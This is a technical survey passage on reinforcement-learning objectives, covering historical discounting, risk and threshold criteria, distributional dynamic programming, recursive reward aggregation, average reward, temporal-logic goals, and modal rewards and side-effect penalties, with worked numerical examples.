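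One response is to treat each step as a separate generation with its own preferences about the whole future, and to combine those preferences. If there are infinitely many generations, each with positive weight and bounded utilities, the weights must shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. Some finite number of early generations can then outweigh all the rest, which Pitis considers not much better than letting the first generation decide alone.

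Another response is to ignore time and choose the unchanging policy with the highest average value across all generations. The procrastinator would then work forever, which gives every generation a value of 3.00. This policy is inefficient, because playing once at the start would raise the first generation's value to 3.20 without lowering any other generation's.

The conflict between efficiency and equal treatment is general. Suppose generations alternate forever between good and bad lives: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... Improving the second life gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... By efficiency, the new sequence is better, since one generation gains and none loses. But both sequences contain infinitely many good and bad lives, so one is a rearrangement of the other. If equal treatment means that it never matters which generation gets which life, the two must be equally good. This argument depends on infinitely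 many generations changing places at once, so a weaker rule that allows only finitely many to do so avoids this conflict.

Pitis proposes two compromises. One is to reset the weights every N steps, so that each group of N steps follows its own first member. The procrastinator would then play once every N days. The other is "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of earlier preferences. At each step, an aim's new weight is

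η × (old weight × γᵢ/g) + (1 − η) × (weight under today's preferences)

where η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the full repair, and at η = 0 each step follows its own preferences. With η = 0.95 and g = 0.9, the play weight levels off at about 11% of the work weight instead of falling towards zero. After ten steps, the procrastinator would accept a day of play that paid more than 2.8, instead of 107.

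Pitis tests historical discounting on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten steps, it gradually stops valuing play for its own sake and comes to value an occasional day off, with γ = 0.9. How it values work does not change. The table shows some of the results, with each plan valued according to the agent's preferences at the first step.

| η | Best plan | Value at the first step |
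| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then play every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then play every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

Moving from η = 1 to η = 0.98 lowers the first decision-maker's value by only 0.002. It can benefit later ones much more, since an agent whose tastes have fully changed values a day off every ten steps at about 3.31, compared with 3.00 for working forever. But at η = 0.98, the agent still works for about 40 steps after its tastes have changed before it takes a day off. At η = 0.9 the wait is much shorter, but the first decision-maker loses about 3% of its value. The mathematics doesn't determine which η is fairest, so a designer who picks one is also deciding how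 long the preferences of earlier generations, or of an earlier self, constrain later decisions.

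## Safe totals: risk, thresholds and worst moments

Some people would accept a lower average total to make it more certain. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent needs memory to do this. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance |
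| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Take the opposite of what chance paid | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent's score is the mean minus λ times the variance, the first policy scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and the second scores 1. The second is better when λ is above 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first payment. Without that memory, its best policy at any λ is to always take 1.

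Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state solves the problem. If the state includes the first payment, a reward of 1 for the opposite choice makes the second policy optimal. But an agent that applied the variance penalty again at its second step would abandon the plan if the first payment was 1, because no uncertainty would remain and a certain 2 is better than a certain 1. Like the procrastinator, the agent has to keep to a plan it no longer prefers.

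The preference is also hard to defend, because always taking 1 never leaves the agent with less than the opposite policy and half the time leaves it with 1 more. Variance counts unexpectedly high totals as well as unexpectedly low ones, so penalizing it heavily can make an agent give up rewards.

A threshold gives an agent a better reason to remember past rewards. Suppose a market trader has two days to earn her rent of 2. On the first day she earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the second she can choose a safe pitch that pays 1 or a risky one that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Her expected total is 1.5 whatever she does, so the standard objective ranks all her policies equally. If she ignores the first day's earnings, her chance of earning the rent is 50%. If she takes the safe pitch after earning 1 and the risky one after earning 0, her chance is 75%.

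### Ranking certain histories also fixes the attitude to risk

Economists usually model caution with a concave utility function, whose slope falls as the total rises. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, even though the gamble is worth $1 million on average. A designer might hope to build this caution into the reward by finding a second Markov reward whose return is, say, the square root of the original return.

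Their Theorem 2 rules this out. Take two Markov rewards with the same γ, which must be at least 0.5, and let G₁ and G₂ be their returns. If G₁ and G₂ rank all histories in the same order, then

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b above zero. One return is just a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so the two rewards also rank all gambles alike. A designer who settles how the reward ranks certain histories has therefore settled its attitude to risk as well. The usual risk-averse utilities (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic) all bend the return, so none of them can be the return of another Markov reward.

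For example, raising the first reward from 0 to 1 raises the square root of an undiscounted total by 1 if nothing follows, but by only about 0.16 if later rewards add 9. A Markov reward for the first step can't depend on what comes later.

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that cannot occur in the agent's world. Skalse and Abate note that the result can fail if it only has to hold for possible histories. In a tree-shaped world, where branches never rejoin and the original rewards stop at the end of each branch, the final state reveals the whole path, so a reward placed there can change the total into any function of the original total. They consider this case less relevant because the designer would need a detailed map of the world, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one. The case still suggests a repair, because state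 augmentation makes any world more like a tree.

They also leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5. In practice γ is almost always higher, typically 0.9 or more.

### Limits on average totals

Another way to ask for safety is to set a limit on a second total. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises the expected return from one reward while keeping the expected return from another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent moves twice, left or right each time. We can call the two rewards earnings and safety, and require that expected safety not fall below zero.

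| History | Earnings | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left, left | 1 | −1 |
| left, right | 0 | −1 |
| right, left | 1 | −1 |
| right, right | 0 | 1 |

Option A is to go right and then toss a coin for the second move. Option B is to go left twice. Only A meets the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the agent tosses another coin first. It goes right twice if the coin lands tails, and follows A or B as before if it lands heads.

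| Option | Expected earnings | Expected safety | Meets the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| A on heads, right twice on tails | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| B on heads, right twice on tails | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B earns more, so the preference has reversed. Expected return cannot produce this reversal, because mixing two options equally with the same third option halves the difference between their expected returns but does not change its sign, as the independence axiom requires. Adding memory to the state therefore does not help, since even a reward that depends on the entire history cannot reproduce this ranking.

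Penalties don't solve the problem either. Suppose the reward is earnings plus w times safety. If w is below ½, the agent does best to end with a left move, which breaks the limit. If w is above ½, it does best to go right twice and earn nothing. At ½, going right twice ties with the two histories that earn 1, so the reward gives the same value to a policy that breaks the limit and to the best one that meets it, which earns 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for any objective that first requires one expected return to reach a limit and then maximises another. No Markov reward ranks policies as such an objective does unless the two rewards already rank policies identically, or the limit makes no difference because every policy reaches it or none exceeds it.

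Limits on averages are also a weak form of safety. The last option in the table meets the limit, but half of its runs have a safety total of −1. Someone who wants every run to be safe has to judge each run's total separately.

### Carrying the total so far

The trader can do this if she keeps track of her earnings. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a number called the stock to the agent's state, an idea they credit to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus all rewards so far. The trader's stock starts at −2 because she owes 2 in rent, and she can pay if it finishes at zero or above.

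With discounting, the stock c changes after a reward r to

c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. If an agent needs a return of 2 and receives a reward of 1 at γ = 0.9, its stock goes from −2 to about −1.11. It now needs a return of about 1.11 from the next step onward, because that return is discounted by 0.9 when measured from the start.

Knowing the stock is not enough if the agent predicts only its average future return, since the trader's two pitches have the same average. Distributional dynamic programming stores the whole distribution instead:

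1. For each state, stock and action, keep an estimate of how likely each future return is.
2. Update the estimate by combining the immediate reward with γ times the returns possible from the next state and stock.
3. Add the current stock to every possible return, and score the resulting distribution by the chosen objective.
4. Choose the action with the highest score, and repeat.

Suppose the trader wants to maximize her chance of finishing at zero or above. After a good first day her stock is −1. The safe pitch then gets her to 0 for certain, while the risky one gets her to −1 or 1, so she plays safe. After a bad first day her stock is −2. The safe pitch then leaves her at −1, while the risky one leaves her at −2 or 0, so she gambles. If she instead wants to minimize her average shortfall, the two pitches tie after a bad first day.

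Tail risk takes an extra step. A common measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst share τ of cases, such as the worst 10%. The method cannot score actions by this measure directly, but Bäuerle and Ott showed how to turn the problem into one about shortfalls. For a starting stock c₀, the agent maximises

−c₀ + (1/τ) E[min(c₀ + G, 0)]

where G is the return. The agent first learns to minimise the expected shortfall for every stock, then searches a grid for the c₀ that gives the highest value. At the best c₀, −c₀ marks the upper edge of the worst cases.

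To get a total reward within a target range, the designer tracks the same reward with two stocks, one starting at minus the lower end of the range and the other at minus the upper end. The agent minimises the total's expected shortfall below the lower end plus its expected excess above the upper end. If some policy always produces a total within the range, this method finds one.

### What distributional dynamic programming can optimise

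The guarantees of Ávila Pires and colleagues depend on three conditions. First, if one set of outcomes is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when chance picks the starting point. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. Third, if the process never ends, a small change in the distribution must change the score by at most a proportional amount.

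| Objective | Known last step, no discounting | Known last step, discounting | No last step, discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected return | yes | yes | yes |
| Average distance from a target | yes | yes | yes |
| Tail risk, with a search for c₀ | yes | yes | yes |
| Target range | yes | yes | yes |
| Average squared distance from a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Chance of beating a threshold | yes | yes | no guarantee |
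| Chance of beating a threshold by a fixed margin | yes | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The threshold objective can fail when there is no last step, because the agent can keep postponing its reward. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and its only objective is a return above zero. Waiting one step and then collecting is just as good as collecting now, so the agent may wait again at every step and never collect the reward.

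The variance penalty fails the first condition. At λ = 3, a coin toss between 1 and 2 scores 0.75, while a certain 1 scores 1, even though the toss never yields less than 1. This is why the agent in the opening example abandons its plan even if its state includes the first payment.

For most of the objectives in the table, the stock matters more than the distributions. If the score is the expected value of some function f of the final stock, and there is no discounting, a Markov reward of f(c′) − f(c) on the larger state gives the same ranking, because the rewards add up to the final value of f minus its starting value. The square-root utility for doughnuts worked the same way. Ávila Pires and colleagues derive a similar reward for some discounted objectives.

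Storing distributions extends the range slightly. One objective treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable, whether it is one in a million or a certainty. No expected utility can represent this objective, but the method can optimise it when there is a known last step and no discounting. Storing distributions also lets a designer evaluate one policy under several objectives without learning new estimates for each.

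### One agent, many targets

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network version called DηN and tested it on small grids. In the first test, a single trained agent received different starting stocks and had to produce returns between −8 and 7 by combining positive and negative rewards. Over 30 training runs, the average error was at most 0.15 for every target. The agent reached smaller targets by waiting before collecting the reward when γ was ½ and there was only one source of reward.

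In the tail-risk test, the agent could go to a safe cell worth 1 or to a cell worth 3, but beside the second cell it had a 50% chance of losing 2. It chose the safe cell more often as τ fell. The direct risky route yields 1 or 3 before discounting, so its worst case is almost the same as the safe cell, with a difference of less than 0.01 at the test's γ of 0.997. The result therefore confirms that the agent responds to τ, but hardly shows that it can avoid serious losses. In some episodes the agent earned nothing, because errors in its estimates made all actions look equally good and it moved at random.

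The hardest test was the video game Pong, where the agent had to reach a chosen score difference instead of winning by as much as possible. The researchers cut games from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds because a point scored after a minute would change the discounted return by only 0.07. For targets from −4 to 2, average errors were between 0.14 and 0.29. For a target of 4, the agent's average score difference was only 2.26, probably because its training data contained too few useful examples of such high scores.

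The agent needed to train with many different stocks, so the researchers changed the stock in recorded experiences and recalculated what followed, much as reward-machine algorithms use counterfactual experiences. Without this step, they could not reproduce the Pong results.

### Replacing the sum

Sometimes the total is the wrong thing to measure. A search for a new drug may need only one excellent compound, and a network route is only as good as its weakest link. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the states and rewards unchanged and replaces the rule for combining rewards.

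The Bellman equation works because the return has a recursive form, r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step. Other summaries have one too:

- Maximum: M = max(r, γM′)
- Minimum: N = min(r, γN′)

If an action leads to a known next state, the agent can compare actions by putting the best M′ or N′ from that state into the formula. Discounting distorts the minimum when rewards are positive, because it shrinks later rewards. For a constant reward of 5, the discounted minimum falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

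Some summaries of a run's rewards require tracking more than one number. For the mean, the recursion tracks a count and a sum, both starting at 0 at the end of the run. It works backwards, adding 1 to the count and the reward r to the sum at each step, then divides the sum by the count. Tracking a third number, the sum of squared rewards, is enough for the variance. The method does not directly handle the median, because no fixed number of tracked values is enough to calculate it exactly.

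A recursive formula can score a policy correctly without finding the best one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 and then chooses between a single reward of 5 and three rewards of 4. The single 5 has the higher mean from that point on, but over the whole run it gives a mean of 2.5, while the three 4s give 3. Choosing the best mean at each step therefore gives the worse result from the start. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and no such policy exists here. Maximum and minimum avoid this problem because raising the maximum or minimum of the later rewards can never lower that of the whole run.

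Random rewards cause a separate difficulty. If each of two steps independently gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 7.5, but the maximum of the two expected rewards is 5. According to Tang and colleagues, Quah and Quek (2006) confused the two quantities in an early method for maximum rewards, and later work corrected the error by adding variables to the state.

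The agent may need those variables to choose well. Suppose it can choose between a certain reward of 8 and a 40% chance of 15. If its best reward so far is 0, the certain 8 gives an expected maximum of 8, and the gamble gives 6. If its best so far is 10, the gamble is better, with an expected maximum of 12 instead of 10. Changing the rule therefore does not remove the need for memory when outcomes are random. Tang and colleagues use distributions to extend their recursion to random environments, but leave a full study of these problems to later work.

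In their simulated moon landing, an agent trained on the discounted sum learned a smooth, balanced descent. Maximising the largest single reward led to aggressive thrusting and a higher risk of hard landings, while maximising the smallest led to a cautious descent with fewer crashes. When they subtracted the variance from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because the large reward for landing or penalty for crashing would have raised the variance.

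In a final test, an agent divided money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500 index, using data from 2006 to 2021. Its objective was a recursively calculated Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Over five training runs, its Sharpe ratio on test data averaged 1.12 (standard deviation across runs 0.92), compared with 0.48 (0.79) and 0.29 (1.22) for two methods that convert the ratio into rewards for each step. With this much variation, five runs are too few to be confident that the recursive method is better.

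## Goals without a deadline: what discounting does to the distant future

Discounting can make an agent fail even when the designer cares only about the plain sum of its penalties. Georgiev and colleagues show this with a robot on a line of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts in cell 0 and steps left or right, but stepping left from cell 0 leaves it in place. The penalty for each step is one more than the number of the cell where the step starts. Once the robot reaches the goal in cell 5, it can stop and incur no more penalties.

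Without discounting, walking straight to the goal incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying in cell 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever, so the robot should go. With discounting, the total penalty is 1/(1 − γ) for staying and 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴ for going.

| γ | Staying in cell 0 forever | Walking to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.1 |

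At γ = 0.9 the optimal robot never leaves cell 0, because the later penalties in its endless series have almost no weight. It prefers the goal only when γ is above about 0.916. More training doesn't help, since staying put is the best policy under this objective. Georgiev and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise wherever an agent can reach a goal but can also go round in a circle, because some choice of penalties and γ makes circling forever optimal.

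Discounting shrinks the weight of future harms in the same way. The table shows what fraction of its weight a harm keeps if it comes 100 or 1,000 steps after the action that causes it.

| γ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

At γ = 0.9, an agent will accept a harm of 37,000 in 100 steps' time for a gain of 1 now. If it makes ten decisions per second, that harm is only ten seconds away. A higher γ pushes the problem further into the future but doesn't remove it. The engineer who sets γ may not believe that later harm matters less, unlike someone who discounts the welfare of later generations.

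### Average reward

In a task that always ends, such as a board game or a language model's answer, the designer can set γ to 1. In an endless task, an alternative is to maximise the average reward, the long-run mean reward per step:

r̄ = lim E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]/T, as T goes to infinity

Staying in cell 0 gives an average reward of −1 per step. Any policy that reaches the goal has an average reward of 0, so the robot now goes to the goal. But it may first spend a thousand steps in cell 0, because its average reward would still be 0, even though its total reward would be −1,015 instead of −15. Anything that happens only finitely often doesn't affect the average reward, including a terrible accident that the agent recovers from.

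*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay on the road or turn off to the station and come back. Under any Markov reward, a car that visits once and then stays on the road has the same average reward as a car that never visits. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. The single visit then affects every later reward, and so the average.

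Two stricter criteria deal with one-off events more generally. The first, bias optimality, breaks ties between policies with the same average by comparing their bias, the expected sum of the differences rₜ − r̄. On the line, r̄ is 0 for every policy that reaches the goal, so the bias is just the total reward. It is −15 for going straight there and −1,015 for waiting a thousand steps first. Average-reward algorithms already have to learn something similar to the bias. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out that the average reward doesn't show which states are better than others, so the algorithm also estimates differences between state values.

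The other criterion is Blackwell optimality, which a policy satisfies if it is optimal for every γ from some critical value up to 1. On the line, that policy is to walk straight to the goal, and the critical value is about 0.916. Every finite Markov decision process has a stationary Blackwell-optimal policy, and that policy also maximises the average reward.

Both criteria still prioritize long-run reward. Suppose an action causes a one-time harm that lowers the reward by a million, then raises the reward by 0.001 per step forever. Once γ is within a billionth of 1, the gain outweighs the harm, so a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the action. A designer who wants to prevent this has to limit the harm separately.

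### Naik and colleagues' case against discounting

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong basis for continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, is a co-author. The argument concerns function approximation, where an agent uses a compact representation, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every policy.

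Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is the highest in every state. Such a policy always exists in the tabular case, but a function approximator may be unable to represent it. The policies it can represent may each be better in some states and worse in others.

Suppose a data centre's controller cannot tell day from night and must use one setting for both. Setting A earns 3 by day and 0 by night, while setting B earns 0 by day and 2.8 by night. Day and night alternate, and γ is 0.9.

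| Setting | Value from daytime | Value from night-time | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15.8 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 13.3 | 14.7 | 1.4 |

A is better by day and B is better by night, so neither is optimal by the usual definition. To choose between them, the designer has to combine the two values into one number. Naik and colleagues object to using the value from the start state, because a long-lived agent may never see that state again. A more natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. Here that gives 15 for A and 14 for B, which are the average rewards divided by 1 − γ. This formula holds for every γ, because an agent that starts from its long-run mix of states expects the average reward r̄ at every step, so the discount factor doesn't affect the ranking.

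Discounting affects ordinary algorithms, which choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. In Naik and colleagues' example, going left pays 1 at once and going right pays 2 after a delay. If the larger payment comes on the fifth step, after which both routes lead back to the start, going right doubles the average reward. Q-learning nevertheless goes left whenever the discount factor γ is below 0.84. A higher γ would solve this, but how high it must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know beforehand.

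Expected return from a fixed start state ranks all policies, so maximising it is an optimisation problem. The paper's title therefore overstates its case. The better objection is that expected return from the start state may be a poor objective.

Average reward alone can't always rank all policies either. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the common assumption that the world is "communicating", which ensures that the best average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts. If some choices are irreversible, one policy can have a higher average than another from one starting state and a lower average from a different one. The designer then has to weight the starting states here too.

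Discounting can also be part of an algorithm without being the objective. Naik and colleagues allow that an algorithm could use discounted values to maximise the average reward, with γ as a tuning parameter.

### Average-reward algorithms

Algorithms for average reward date back to at least 1993, when Schwartz introduced R-learning, which *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes as structurally identical to Q-learning. The agent keeps a running estimate of the average reward, r̄, and moves Q(s, a) towards r − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). A later variant, RVI Q-learning, has convergence guarantees.

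Work on deep versions has increased recently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) cites Adamczyk and colleagues' 2025 average-reward version of soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for controlling robots. It also cites reward centering, a 2024 method that subtracts the estimated average from each reward and can be used with discounting. In the data centre, at γ = 0.999, setting A is worth about 1,501 by day and 1,499 by night, so a network has to learn a difference of 1.5 between two very large numbers. Centering makes this easier by removing the 1,500 they share.

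*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents ACPO, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises average reward while keeping average costs within limits. It needed new theory because a standard result for comparing two policies under discounting stops being useful as γ approaches 1.

Results can look quite different depending on the measure. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) compares an average-reward agent with the usual version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, over a million steps. The average-reward agent had the higher average reward in most runs, but its returns per episode were much lower, at under 1,000. This can happen if a robot collects reward quickly but falls often, because a fall ends the episode, while the average also includes reward collected after the reset.

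### Goals in temporal logic

Another option is to state the goal directly in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing endless histories. Computer scientists first used it to check that systems behave correctly. Its operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually", and ¬ means "not".

- G ¬spill: the robot never spills anything.
- F goal: the robot eventually reaches the goal.
- G F charger: the robot returns to its charger infinitely often.

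The agent maximises the probability that its history satisfies the formula. Under F goal, the robot on the line scores 1 if it ever arrives and 0 otherwise, so staying in cell 0 is no longer attractive. But the score is the same whether it arrives after five steps or a million.

Researchers usually translate the formula into an automaton with rewards, much like a reward machine, so that they can use ordinary algorithms. For F goal, the obvious reward is 1 on first arrival. If the agent arrives at step k, its return is γᵏ, so the agent is rewarded for speed as well as success.

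Suppose a robot has to reach the next floor. If it takes the stairs, it arrives in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks for good. If it waits, a lift comes with a fixed probability at each step, so the robot is certain to arrive eventually. Under F goal, it should wait. At γ = 0.99, taking the stairs is worth 0.891.

| Chance per step that the lift comes | Value of waiting at γ = 0.99 | γ above which waiting is better |
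| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.99989 |

The right γ depends on how often the lift comes, which the robot has yet to learn. Changing the reward can't fix this. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward with a fixed γ captures "eventually reach" for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. If the lift never comes, the reward has to favour the stairs by some margin. The early steps determine nearly all of a discounted return. If the lift is slow enough, waiting for it looks the same over those steps as waiting for one that never comes, so the reward still favours the stairs. The proof extends to "always avoid".

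A goal of returning to a state infinitely often needs a more elaborate reward. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors, one for the states the agent should keep visiting and another for all other states. For example, each visit to the charger earns a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. If other steps had no discount, b visits would give a return of 1 − γ_Bᵇ, and endless visits would give 1. The value approaches the probability of satisfying the temporal logic formula as the discount factors approach 1.

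If the other discount factor is exactly 1, the Bellman equation can have several solutions, as Xuan (2024) shows in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*. In a state that leads only to itself, with no reward and no discount, the equation reduces to V = V, which any number satisfies. Xuan fixes this by requiring a value of 0 wherever the agent can no longer reach the states it should revisit.

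Average reward with memory handles the first two formulas well. Alur and colleagues show that if a machine gives a reward of 1 per step from the first arrival onwards, the expected average equals the probability of arriving. For "infinitely often", they prove that no single machine works in every world if its only input is whether the agent is at the charger, because visits can be endless but so rare that they barely affect the average. Le and colleagues avoid this problem with a machine that also tracks the world's states and records which transitions have occurred, but its size can grow exponentially.

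### Learning from finite data

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* which formulas an agent can learn with a finite-sample guarantee. Such a guarantee fixes the number of samples in advance, based on the size of the world and the permitted error and chance of failure. After that many samples, the policy must be close to optimal with the required probability, whatever the transition probabilities are.

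They prove that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "the pole stays up for 100 steps". None of the three formulas above qualifies.

The central example has two possible worlds. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. Otherwise nothing happens, and until something does, the agent can only guess which world it is in. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 samples if p is 0.01, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p.

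Discounting avoids this difficulty by making distant success almost worthless. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, even the correct action has an expected return of only about 0.0001, so either action is close to optimal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows more generally that a finite-sample guarantee is possible for any computable objective, because a long enough initial part of the history determines the objective's value to any desired accuracy.

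According to Yang and colleagues, a designer can get around their result by adding a deadline, accepting whatever error bound the data allow, or supplying extra knowledge, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability.

Recent work has mostly weakened the guarantee instead. Le and colleagues run a discounted learner in rounds. In round k, they set γ to 1 − 1/k, the permitted error to 1/k and the permitted chance of failure to 1/k². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the learner returns is optimal.

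Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar result for "eventually reach" without rewards or discounting. In each round, their algorithm halves the permitted error, the permitted chance of failure and its guess at the smallest transition probability. Once the guess is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within that error is exactly optimal. A user who doesn't know the gap can't tell whether the algorithm has reached that point.

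Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*, instead ensure that the agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that this still allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. Shao (2025) observes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that earlier methods with optimality guarantees need a lot of data and leave it unclear how to choose their key settings.

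### When discounting is the right choice

If γ is the probability of surviving each step, discounting represents a real risk in the environment. Suppose the robot on the line has a 0.1 probability of being switched off after every step. Its expected undiscounted cost is 10 if it stays in cell 0 and 11.4 if it sets out for the goal, so staying is better. Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting might be fine in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets.

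A lower γ also makes learning faster and more stable. To cut its largest error to 1% of the initial size, value iteration may need 44 passes at γ = 0.9, about 460 at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

These advantages justify discounting when the consequences that matter arrive soon enough. A designer who knows that any harm will appear within 100 steps can choose γ = 0.999 and keep at least 90% of the harm's weight. If the delay has no known limit, no fixed γ is safe, so the designer needs an undiscounted objective or a separate constraint, and has to accept weaker guarantees about what the agent will learn from finite data.

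## Keeping options open and varying behaviour: values that memory does not capture

A robot starts in a workshop with a door to a storeroom. Its designer wants it to fetch a parcel from the storeroom, but also to be able to return to the workshop at all times. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. Suppose the robot goes in, takes the parcel and waits there. If the state doesn't describe the lock, the history is the same in both buildings, but the robot has broken the instruction only in the second.

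Suppose the parcel is worth 1 and losing the way back is worth −2. Going in and waiting is then worth 1 in the first building and −1 in the second, while staying in the workshop is worth 0 in both, so the designer's ranking of the two policies reverses. But any reward for histories must rank the policies the same way in both buildings, even with a complete memory, because the robot never tries the door and each policy therefore produces the same history in both.

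### Modal rewards

Skalse and Abate call such instructions modal tasks, because they concern what is possible and not only what happens. Their modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the state, the action and the transition function τ, which gives all the probabilities of moving between states. For example, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't reach the start.

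Their Theorem 3 has two parts. In any one world, some Markov reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does, but no single Markov reward does so in every world unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The first part holds because a designer who knows τ can use R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ). In the second building, this means giving −1 for entering the storeroom. The second part follows from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous if one Markov reward gives the right ranking in every world. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular modal task needs different Markov rewards in different worlds, but the example of the two buildings shows this for the instruction about returning.

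A designer who knows the building may be content with the first part. She has to list every state from which the robot can't get back, and update the list whenever somebody changes a lock. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in a world nobody has modelled.

They also expect modal instructions to be more robust when an agent trains in a simulator. If the simulator underestimates a danger, an agent that learned only to avoid unsafe states may pass too close to one. An agent that avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state keeps some distance.

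The designer could add the type of lock to the state and penalise entering the storeroom only when the door locks. This works for obstacles she has thought of, but the robot might also get stuck below a steep ramp or in a lift that needs a key card.

Alternatively, the agent can learn what is possible and use this to calculate its own reward. Skalse and Abate outline such a method but don't test it. The agent learns separate Q-values for an auxiliary task, such as returning to the start, and its main reward depends on how well it could do that task from its current state. They suggest multiplying the ordinary reward by a factor that is close to 1 if the agent can return and 0 if it can't. This can backfire when rewards are negative. If every step gives a reward of −1, multiplying by 0 removes the penalty, so the robot has a reason to lock itself in. Subtracting a large enough amount from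 the reward in states from which the robot can't return avoids this.

### Penalising lost options

Research on side effects had already produced penalties of this kind. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase if the designer forgot to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β times a measure of lost options from the reward at each step. The measure compares the agent's state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

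d(s; b) = the average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. Without discounting, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. Discounting also makes it decrease as the number of steps increases.

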